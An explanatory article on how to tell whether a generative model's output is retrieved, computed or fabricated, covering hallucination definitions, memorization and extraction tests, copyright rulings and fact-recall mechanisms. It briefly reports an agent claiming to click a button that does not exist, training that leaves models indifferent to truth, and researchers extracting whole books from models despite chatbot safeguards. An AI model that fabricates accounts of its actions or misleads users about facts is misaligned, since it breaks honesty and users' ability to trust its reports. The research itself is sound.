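# Distinguishing retrieval, computation and fabrication in the outputs of generative AI models

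## What do retrieval, computation and fabrication mean for a generative model?

A generative AI model is a computer program trained on a large stock of examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. The most widely used kind is the language model, which underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A user might ask a language model for the opening lines of a novel, the total of a column of figures, or a scientific article that supports some claim. The model may reproduce the lines from data it has stored (retrieval), work out the total (computation), and make up the article (fabrication). All three kinds of output can be worded with the same confidence, but each needs a different kind of check.

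### How a language model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until the model predicts the next token in its training texts well. These parameters contain all of the model's stored information and abilities. The model has no separate copy of the texts and no index of where a statement came from.

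When a user sends a question, the model works from its parameters and its context, i.e. everything it has received or written in the current exchange, including documents and tool results. It turns the tokens of the context into lists of numbers, passes these through a fixed stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, usually with some randomness. The program appends that token to the context and runs the whole pass again. The probability of an answer made of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on is therefore a product:

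P(answer | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × P(t₃ | context, t₁, t₂) × …

No term in this product records a source. A token can score highly because the training data contained this sentence many times, because the layers have just derived it, or because tokens of that sort usually appear in that position. The reader sees only the chosen token, not the reason for its score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, as the real date is in autumn. Any one of these dates could pass for a remembered fact if read alone, and only the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing.

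Generating text word by word explains why the outputs look alike, but Kalai and colleagues reject it as an explanation for why some of them are false. Any probability distribution over whole texts implies a distribution over the next word for every possible beginning, so writing one word at a time has no more statistical significance for a model than it has for a human speaker.

### The three origins

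Retrieval means producing content that the parameters or the context already hold. Its most literal form is verbatim reproduction. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Llama 3.1 70B can generate the whole of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from a prompt consisting of little more than the first chapter heading. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define what they call memorization by its exactness, and add that it typically survives only small changes to the wording of the prompt.

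A model can recall a fact without repeating any one training text. For example, it can state that Paris is the capital of France under many phrasings of the question. Nwadike and colleagues call this "comprehension", but the term overstates what is an association between tokens that holds up under paraphrase. A model may also correctly answer "Who is A's mother?" with B but fail to answer "Who is B's son?" with A, a failure known as the reversal curse.

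A model can also retrieve from its context, by using a document that the user or a search tool has supplied. To separate this from fact recall, researchers set the two against each other. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the prompt contains a false capital city as a distractor. The experimenters let the model write up to ten tokens and label the response "memorized" if it favours the true capital and "in-context" if it favours the distractor. As a check they compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two names:

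ŷ = the city y, out of {stored capital, supplied capital}, with the highest log P(y | prompt)

The two procedures agree closely. The method works because the prompt contradicts what the model has stored. When the document and the model's memory agree, both lead to the same answer, so the method cannot label which one the model used.

Computation means deriving a result from inputs by steps, which can take place in three places. The first is inside the network, during the single pass that yields one token. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed sequence of operations. Many problems instead need a chain s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, in which each result determines the next operation and the process halts only when some condition H(x, sₖ) = 1 holds. The length k depends on the input, so it can exceed what a fixed number of layers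 can carry out. The second place is written reasoning, also called chain of thought, which can get around this limit. The model writes an intermediate result, which joins the context, and the next pass builds on it. In an idealised analysis that they cite, a model with t(n) written steps for an input of length n can simulate any Turing machine computation of t(n) steps.

The remaining place where computation can happen is a tool, such as a calculator or a program that the system actually runs. The tool derives the result, while the model writes the request and copies the result from its context, and it can make a mistake at either step. If no tool ran, a sentence that reports a tool's result is not computation, even if it looks like it.

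Fabrication is specific content that a model presents as fact, or as the result of an action, without basing it on stored data, a source or a computation. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, including "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning". All three would suit a computer science dissertation, but none was correct. Systems that act on a user's behalf can also fabricate. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a web-browsing agent that states it will click the "Submit" button on a page whose only buttons are labelled "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel".

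Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched training corpora for the sources of models' false statements and sorted the statements into three classes: the correct fact was in the data (Type A), a false version was in the data or the model took a fact out of context (Type B), or neither was there (Type C). Only Type C counts as fabrication in their scheme. The results show why errors should not be classified by appearance. The names of non-existent software packages look invented, but they often appeared verbatim in the training data. For the colleges that US senators attended, the data often contained the right information, but the models still gave wrong answers. Type A is arguably the hardest class to interpret, because a corpus shows what a model could have stored, not what it did store. If a model never stored a senator's college in its parameters, its wrong answer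 may be as much a fabrication as any Type C error.

Retrieval and computation also overlap. Researchers at Goodfire removed the components of language models' parameters that few training examples use. Performance on pure memorization fell to between 3 and 16 percent of its original level, while logical reasoning held steady or improved slightly. The effect on arithmetic and fact recall was in between. Models thus appear to solve sums like 30 + 60 partly with the same components that hold memorized text, much as people rely on multiplication tables.

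### Origin and truth

Whether a statement is true doesn't determine where it came from. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" under "Factual errors and fabrications". But people were repeating that false claim long before language models existed, and a model that outputs it is very probably repeating it too. A model can also make a true statement without having stored the fact, and *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible example. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or may only have associated a Swedish-sounding name with Sweden.

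| Origin | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Paris is the capital of France | Recalled misconception: the Great Wall of China is visible from space |
| Computation | LADDER contains 2 Ds, after a count | Miscalculation: DEEPSEEK contains 3 Ds, after a count that went wrong |
| Fabrication | Lucky guess: Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, on the strength of the name alone | An invented title for Adam Kalai's dissertation |

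The qualifying phrases in the table affect which row an example belongs in. "Sweden" moves up to the first row if the model has stored Lindgren's birthplace. The DEEPSEEK example could also move. Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to reply with the number only, and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". We can't tell from a bare digit whether the model counted badly or did not count. Goodfire reports a clearer case of miscalculation. After the removal described above, a model set out the steps of a school word problem correctly and then got the final arithmetic wrong, so its written work shows where the error occurred.

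A single answer can fall into several cells at once. Suppose a school librarian gives a model two figures, 240 loans last year and 300 this year, and asks for a newsletter paragraph. The answer opens with Francis Bacon's "Reading maketh a full man", reports that loans rose by 25 percent, and cites a nonexistent article by two researchers, with volume and page numbers. The quotation is verbatim reproduction, the loan figures come from the context, the percentage is a computation on them (60 ÷ 240), and the citation is a fabrication. A single verdict on the whole paragraph would be meaningless, so Ravichander and colleagues first split each response into its smallest checkable units, such as one imported software package or one article title. Even a sentence can be too large a unit. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model states that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature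 for novels about alienation and surrealism. The description of his novels is correct, but Jon Fosse won the prize that year.

### Hallucination and its rivals

Most of the literature calls these failures "hallucination", a word whose meaning has changed. Liu and colleagues trace it to work on machine translation in 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the word came to cover fluent but false statements about the world.

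An answer can be true without being faithful to its source, and the reverse. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied document gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the document. Copying 2001 would have been faithful but wrong. Neither answer has to be fabricated, since 1998 can come from the model's parameters and 2001 from the document.

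The meaning of "extrinsic" has also drifted. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older meaning, an addition that the source cannot verify. *The Map of Misbelief* applies the term to content that is not grounded in the training data, and Kalai and colleagues use it for content that contradicts the training data or external reality. Two published rates of "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore measure different things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts one proposed remedy, which is to treat factuality and hallucination as separate concepts. Judging factuality requires an outside authority on the facts, but hallucination can be judged just by comparing the output with the evidence that the model was supposed to use.

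Liu and colleagues prefer to keep the single term "hallucination" and make its assumptions explicit. An evaluator must specify a reference world W (a document, a database, the state of a web page), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy P for conflicts between sources. A truth function then marks each claim c in the output as true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This helps in comparing tests, but it does not identify fabrication. In one of their examples, a model gives the fictional country of Freedonia a population of two million. The truth function marks that claim "unknown", so the claim would not by itself make the output a hallucination, even though the model plainly invented it. A lucky guess would not count as a hallucination either, because it is true.

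"Confabulation" is a neurological term for patients filling gaps in memory with invented details, without intending to deceive. It fits fabrication better than "hallucination" does, because nothing in the process resembles faulty perception, but it is still an analogy to the human mind.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that both words mislead and that the right one is "bullshit", in the technical sense of Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. As the philosopher Wyatt reconstructs the debate in *Output first*, Frankfurt's bullshitter asserts something without caring whether it is true and intends to hide that indifference. Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, which includes an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, from soft bullshit, which doesn't. They argue that ChatGPT produces at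 least soft bullshit, because it either has no intentions, and so none to convey truths, or has intentions that its design directs at producing convincing text. They apply this to its true outputs as well as its false ones, because the same process generates both.

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied that one should judge the output, not the process. Wyatt gives three reasons. First, models that developers have tuned for correctness appear to track truth to some degree, so it is inaccurate to call them totally indifferent to it. Second, a human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, while it is contentious whether a model could care about anything. Third, the original account treats a list of five non-existent articles and a referee's report that finds real flaws in a draft as equally bullshit. Wyatt's own definition counts an assertion as bullshit if someone offers it as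 a contribution to an inquiry and it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds the earlier replies incomplete, argues that the Frankfurtian critique has implausible implications even on its own terms, and considers its rhetoric counterproductive in education.

Others defend the Frankfurtian reading by arguing that the indifference comes from training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer, because the reward registers fluency, helpfulness and tone but not truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure indifference to truth and reports that such training is associated with greater indifference, including more statements that are true but misleading. But the claim that truth has no influence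 on the reward is too strong, because Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that the same family of methods reduces hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

Neither side of this dispute supplies a term for sorting outputs by origin. The account of Hicks, Humphries and Slater concerns process, but it covers both a correctly recalled capital city and an invented article. Wyatt's account separates those two, but it groups the invented article with vague, trivial and irrelevant remarks, and it would not cover a useful lucky guess.

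### Images and speech

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes reports of hallucination in image, video and audio models as well as in text. A picture makes no claim by itself, so an image generator fabricates, in the sense used here, only if the picture serves as a record. A generated photograph of a meeting that never took place would qualify, as would an "enhanced" number plate with digits that the blurred original did not contain, but a drawing of a dragon would not. The counterpart of verbatim reproduction is a picture that nearly duplicates a training image.

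When a system describes an image, its description should match that image. Liu and colleagues report a distinction between errors in which strong expectations from language override what the image shows and errors in which the system misreads a complicated image. In the first kind, the false detail may well come from a generalization, stored in the model's parameters, about what such scenes contain.

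For a speech transcript, the source is the recording, and fabrication means words that nobody spoke, such as a fluent sentence over a stretch of silence. A misheard word is a different kind of error because it comes from a sound in the recording. When noise completely drowns out a word and the system fills the gap with the most likely one, the transcript may be right, but only by a lucky guess, like "Sweden".

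## How can it be shown that an output copies stored data?

The usual evidence for verbatim reproduction comes from a continuation test. A researcher takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the beginning (the prefix) and checks whether it writes the next part (the suffix) token for token. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues developed the test in a series of papers starting in 2019, and developers still report such results when they release models. The common version uses a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each, or about 37 English words.

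Researchers call a passage "memorized" if the model's parameters encode it and "extracted" if the model reproduces it. Extraction is evidence of memorization, but a passage may be memorized even if attempts to extract it fail. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) states that training text either is or isn't encoded in the model, regardless of whether anyone can extract it.

### From a yes or no to a probability

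The standard test uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so each prefix has exactly one continuation to compare with the original. Chatbots normally choose tokens with some randomness, so it is more informative to measure how often the passage would appear. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, do this by computing p, the probability that the model produces the exact 50-token suffix after the prefix. They run the whole passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens in the suffix, which avoids repeated sampling. If every token has probability 0.99, p is about 0.6. At 0.9 per token it is about 0.005, and at 0.5 it is about 10⁻¹⁵. Ordinary prose has many points where several words would fit, so a model that has not stored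 a passage almost never reaches a high product over 50 tokens. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted when p is at least 0.001, which requires a geometric mean of about 0.87 per token.

The two tests give different results for a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B's greedy continuation departs slightly from the book, so the standard test doesn't count it as a copy. But the exact wording has a probability of 0.14, so the model would produce it about once in every seven attempts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, also counts copies with small differences, such as a changed space around a dash. There are too many near-copies to check individually, because changing at most two of 50 tokens already gives more than 10¹² variants. The paper's method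 keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of those that end within five token edits of the original. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of producing a copy that close to the original. For the *Gatsby* passage it is 0.72, about five times the probability of the exact text.

They ran all four versions of the test on 10,000 Wikipedia passages that were in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public:

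| Test | Exact match | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The strictest test misses about three quarters of what the most lenient one finds. The additional finds are not just noise, because the rates stayed near zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the model's training cutoff.

### Whole books

Average rates like these are small, and AI companies have cited them in court to present memorization as a rare bug. A 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues shows why an average can mislead. They tested 14 models with downloadable parameters on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors suing Meta. For each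 book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and computed p for the second half of each window. They then measured coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one extractable suffix.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random Books3 passages, but its coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book was about 96 percent, and 43 percent of the book lay in suffixes that the model would produce at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs, coverage stayed below 0.4 percent in every model. Most books had similarly low coverage. Popular books were memorized more, probably because quotations and copies of them occur all over the web.

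The result also depends on how much text the tester supplies. In Llama 3.1 70B, about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. Even with long prefixes, some stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* never passed the threshold, although the book was in the training data.

Supplying half of a book to obtain the other half is impractical, so for *Harry Potter* the researchers started Llama 3.1 70B with six tokens, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and fed its own output back to it, adding only the chapter headings. The output matched the 304-page book with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, still obtained long near-verbatim passages from four of them, although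 most attempts recovered a tenth of a book or less.

### How much can the parameters hold?

A model could not store all of its training text in this way. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the limit by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. If there are N strings of S tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of V, they contain N × S × log₂V bits of information. With the study's settings (S = 64, V = 2,048), that is 704 bits per string. A trained model makes the strings cheaper to write down, and the saving measures what it has stored:

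stored bits = N × S × log₂V − Σ −log₂ P(string | model)

As the researchers added strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision rather than 16 increased capacity only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. This is a rough extrapolation, because the models in the random-string experiment had at most 20 million parameters. The rate also varies with the material. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for invented facts alongside the 3.6 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only about 0.8 bits when its models learn random labels. But a lower rate only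 strengthens the conclusion that a large model can keep only a small part of its training text word for word. The book results suggest that this part is distributed very unevenly across the training text.

### Why a match is not proof

A model can produce text from its training data without having stored it. In the simplest case, the prompt is "Repeat after me" followed by the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found that OLMo 2 32B repeats passages from its training data and passages outside it at equal rates, so repeating a passage in response to such a prompt is not evidence that the model stored it.

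The mistake also appears in published research, in less obvious forms. One earlier method searches for an artificial prompt that makes the model output a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. By this test, the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" counts as memorized. Cooper and colleagues reproduced this result with Llama 2 13B, then got the same result for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. The method therefore can't show that Llama 2 stored the Gretzky quotation, though the model may well have done so.

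Short matches can also produce false positives. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90 percent of a book after some additional training on other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the measure counts any run of five matching words, such as "two cups on the table". The experimenters generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, roughly 100 times the length of the book in total, and compared each output with the entire book. They also prompted the model with detailed plot summaries that could reveal some of the wording. Although they removed overlaps with the prompt of five words or more, they ran no controls on unseen books, so it is unclear how much of the 85–90 percent is coincidence. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds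 of words, as genuine extraction.

The remedy in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* is to run every test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. The tester scores N unseen passages in the same way as the passage in question, s, and computes

p̂(s) = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high as s) ÷ (N + 1)

A passage that ranks above all 99 unseen passages gets a p-value of 0.01. If the tester claims memorization only when the p-value is 0.01 or below, the chance of a false claim about an unseen passage is at most 1 percent, provided that the 99 passages are comparable to it.

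Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent copying can be attributed to predictable text. Longer matches are rarer but much stronger evidence of copying. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the second figure comes from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

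Good controls are hard to find. The researchers used Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, published after the model's training, as the control for her earlier novel *The Hunger Games*. They had to remove the new book's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had memorized. The Sherlock Holmes stories cannot have a control of this kind because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead.

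The comparison also reveals memorized text that no one could realistically extract. In Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* scored higher than anything in the unseen control book, but only 12.3 percent would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage at the highest threshold set by the controls, a probability of 10⁻²¹, would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract. Cooper and colleagues calculate that this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Such a passage has left a detectable trace in the model's parameters, but copying it is very unlikely to explain any sentence that a user sees.

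### Lists, licences and other guessable text

Researchers can test whether a model needs a passage in its training data to produce it by removing the passage and training again. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected about 150,000 passages for which, given the first 25 tokens, it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 percent of them. When they deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 percent. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-copy version of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and found many software licences and other boilerplate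 among the completed texts.

The new model could still reproduce some of the deleted passages for two reasons. Some had near-duplicates that the deletion had missed, differing perhaps in a few characters. Others followed a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals, that any competent model can continue. Patterns made up a larger share of the surviving passages when the deletion was stricter. Liu and colleagues found no passage that the new model had composed independently and matched by coincidence.

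Morris and colleagues argue that generating a string doesn't prove that the model memorized it. When they trained on enough text without duplicates, the extraction rate on training passages fell to almost exactly the rate on unseen ones, so they attribute all the remaining successes to generalization. Cooper and colleagues reply that both studies overlook near-duplicates in the text they treat as unseen, and that a negative result for one procedure does not discredit calibrated claims made with another. The second point seems right. When a model reproduces seen and unseen passages equally well, the matched comparison doesn't support a claim of memorization, which is consistent with what Morris and colleagues conclude about their own experiment. It does support one in cases like *Harry Potter*, where the gap is enormous.

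Guessable passages also make up part of the memorization that earlier studies counted. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages that the Pythia models, a family with public training data, complete exactly from a 32-token prefix:

| Category | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies in the training data | Licences, liturgy, web page boilerplate |
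| Reconstruction | A repeating or counting pattern | "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3" |
| Recollection | Neither of these | Rarer legal and religious passages |

Recitation accounted for most memorized passages in every model, but the share from recollection grew from 4.5 percent in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.3 percent in the largest (12 billion). This suggests that larger models retain more text that appears only a few times in their training data.

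Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, doubt that recollection is a distinct process. They trained small pattern-recognition networks to sort passages into categories using only the model's attention weights, the numbers that specify how much each token draws on each earlier one. With the categories of Prashanth and colleagues, plus one for passages the model had not memorized, the lowest F1 score for any category was 64.7 out of 100 (F1 is a combined measure of missed and false classifications). With just three classes, "guess", "recall" and "not memorized", each class scored at least 89.0. Fewer classes make the task easier, but the simpler scheme still scored higher after a correction for this.

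A passage counts as a guess in this scheme if it follows a template or if its suffix largely repeats wording from its prefix. One example in Dentan and colleagues is a list of file names that all end in "go_default_library", with five copies in the training data. Prashanth and colleagues' rules classify it as recollection, although most of the suffix is already in the prompt. By contrast, a news passage about the Germanwings pilot, with 783 copies, counts as recall. Dentan and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of "extractable" passages are guesses. But the high scores do not fully establish that guessing and recall are separate mechanisms. The rule for a guess is based on repetition, which leaves visible diagonal stripes in the attention weights, so the networks may partly be detecting the repetition itself. All the results also come from Pythia models.

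### Searching the training data

The tests so far start from a known training text, but a user usually starts with an output whose source is unknown. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, handles this case for the institute's OLMo models. It searches an index of the training data (several trillion tokens) for passages that match a model's answer word for word. Within seconds, it highlights the longer and more unusual matches and shows the documents that contain them.

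A match between an output and the training data shows only what the model could have stored, as with the corpus searches of Ravichander and colleagues. Common phrases match thousands of documents, and a passage may have come from the user's prompt. A long, distinctive match is stronger evidence, especially if the model also assigns the passage a far higher probability than it assigns to comparable unseen text.

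A search that finds no match is not conclusive either. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that their models had not seen and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one variant, they replaced every second token with a random one, so that no two consecutive tokens of the original survived. After brief training on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the target text exactly, although an exact search of the training data would not have found it. This was a deliberate attack, but excerpts, misspellings and poor transcriptions also occur naturally. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models.

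### Copied images

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps to produce a picture. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues tested one of them, Stable Diffusion, with the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in its training data. They generated 500 pictures per caption and looked for near-identical results. They found copies of about a hundred of these training images, roughly 0.03 percent of a sample they had chosen because copying was likely.

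The low rate is surprising in view of what these models learn to do. During training, a diffusion model receives a noisy image x and has to estimate the clean one. For a finite set of training images x₁, x₂, …, the best possible estimate at noise level σ is a weighted average:

D(x, σ) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² ÷ 2σ²)

As the noise level σ approaches zero, nearly all the weight falls on the training image closest to x. A model that had learned this formula perfectly could therefore output only its training images. Real models produce new images because they learn the formula imperfectly.

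Recent theory offers two explanations for this imperfection. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire et al., 2025) identifies two points in training, one when the model begins to generate good images and a later one when it begins to copy. The time to the first hardly depends on the number of training images, while the time to the second grows in proportion to it. With a large training set, developers can therefore stop training long before copying begins. Kamb and Ganguli point instead to the design of the network. A model that processes small regions of an image separately cannot match the whole picture to one training image, so it assembles a new picture from patches of many. Neither mechanism protects an image that occurs hundreds of times in the training data, and the images that Carlini and colleagues recovered were of this kind.

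### Stored works in court

Within a week of each other in November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether a model contains copies of its training data. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Regional Court held that both the outputs and the lyrics memorized in the model's parameters were reproductions under copyright law. It found that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by coincidence, which is similar to the reasoning behind the continuation test. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

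Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London, but dropped its main claims about training and outputs during the trial. The remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" brought into the United Kingdom. Getty argued only that making the model's parameters had involved copying its photographs, not that the parameters contained them. The High Court decided that a model which does not store or reproduce the works is not an infringing copy.

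The Munich court had evidence of specific stored texts and the London court had none to assess, so the rulings differ less on the technology than is sometimes suggested. In the two American cases decided by early 2026, the judges found that training can be fair use, and they also noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction of their works. Based on Cooper and colleagues' evidence, plaintiffs would have to show this separately for each book and model, which the researchers consider a serious obstacle to class actions. In December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of the infringing copy.

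## How does a model recall a fact, and when is a right answer only a guess?

Tests for verbatim reproduction compare wording, so they can't detect a stored fact that a model can phrase in many ways. To study fact recall, researchers examine or disturb the network while it answers. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this with two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right continuation is "Apple".

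### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

At every position in the text, the network keeps a hidden state, i.e. a list of numbers that represents the text at that point. Each layer updates it by adding two terms:

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here i is the position and ℓ the layer. The attention term, a, brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward term, m, transforms each position separately. The model predicts the next word at the last position, "by", so anything it has stored about Beats Music can affect the prediction only if attention carries it there.

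In the early layers, the feed-forward parts add information about the company to the hidden state at the last token of its name. To see what was added, Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper-middle layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward parts reduced this share by about 88 percent, while switching off the attention parts reduced it by less than 30 percent.

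Meanwhile, attention carries information from "is owned by", which specifies the attribute the prompt asks for, to the last position. In higher layers, attention at the last position extracts "Apple" from the enriched hidden state of the name. In 68 percent of the prompts, the final answer was the top word in at least one of these attention updates. In the subject's hidden state, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention doesn't simply pass on the most prominent attribute.

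Geva and colleagues inferred the order of these steps by blocking attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking access to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking access to the other words at lower layers cut it by 35 to 45 percent.

Attention heads, which are among the units that extract facts, can also store them, as the feed-forward parts do. In 30 percent of the successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J, the parameters of a single attention head also contained the pairing of subject and attribute. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) refines this account by describing recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up.

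### The search for the stored table

Finding the layers that supply a fact is easier than explaining how they do it. A team at Google DeepMind studied how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They isolated five feed-forward layers that take the sum of the vectors for a first name and a surname and produce the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes.

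The sum is a problem for the network. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but it doesn't follow that a Michael Duncan does. The layers need something like a logical AND, which a single neuron could in principle compute:

output = max(0, Michael + Jordan − 1)

Each name is coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the output is 1 only when both are present. The team first considered whether many such neurons work in parallel, each serving several athletes, but two results counted against this. Cutting the connections between the five layers hurt performance, which it should not do if the neurons work in parallel. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about an athlete, but those that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan mostly differed from those that mattered for another.

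They also tested whether the early layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code, which later layers then look up. If so, a probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states) should identify the sport no better than chance until the lookup begins. Instead, its accuracy started at about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for chance, and rose fairly smoothly. A weaker version of the idea may still be right, because the early layers do partly break up the sum of the two names.

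The team did find one neuron with a recognisable role. It responded more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random other athlete 89 percent of the time, and the model's predictions for baseball players got worse without it. Yet on Wikipedia pages it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links". The researchers eventually gave up on a full explanation. They suspect there is little to find, because nothing in the name "Tim Duncan" implies basketball, and a table of such arbitrary pairs follows no general rule.

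Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, construct feed-forward layers that contain chosen facts. This shows that such layers can serve as a table of facts, but training does not necessarily produce the same design.

### How training stores a fact

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked how small models learned to recall facts from biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. No attribute could be derived from another, and the test biographies used sentences that the model had not seen for that person. High accuracy therefore required fact recall, because neither computation nor verbatim reproduction would have been enough.

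At first the models learned only how common each answer was, for example which cities were frequent birthplaces. Their error then stayed for a long time at the lowest level possible without information about individuals, which is the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

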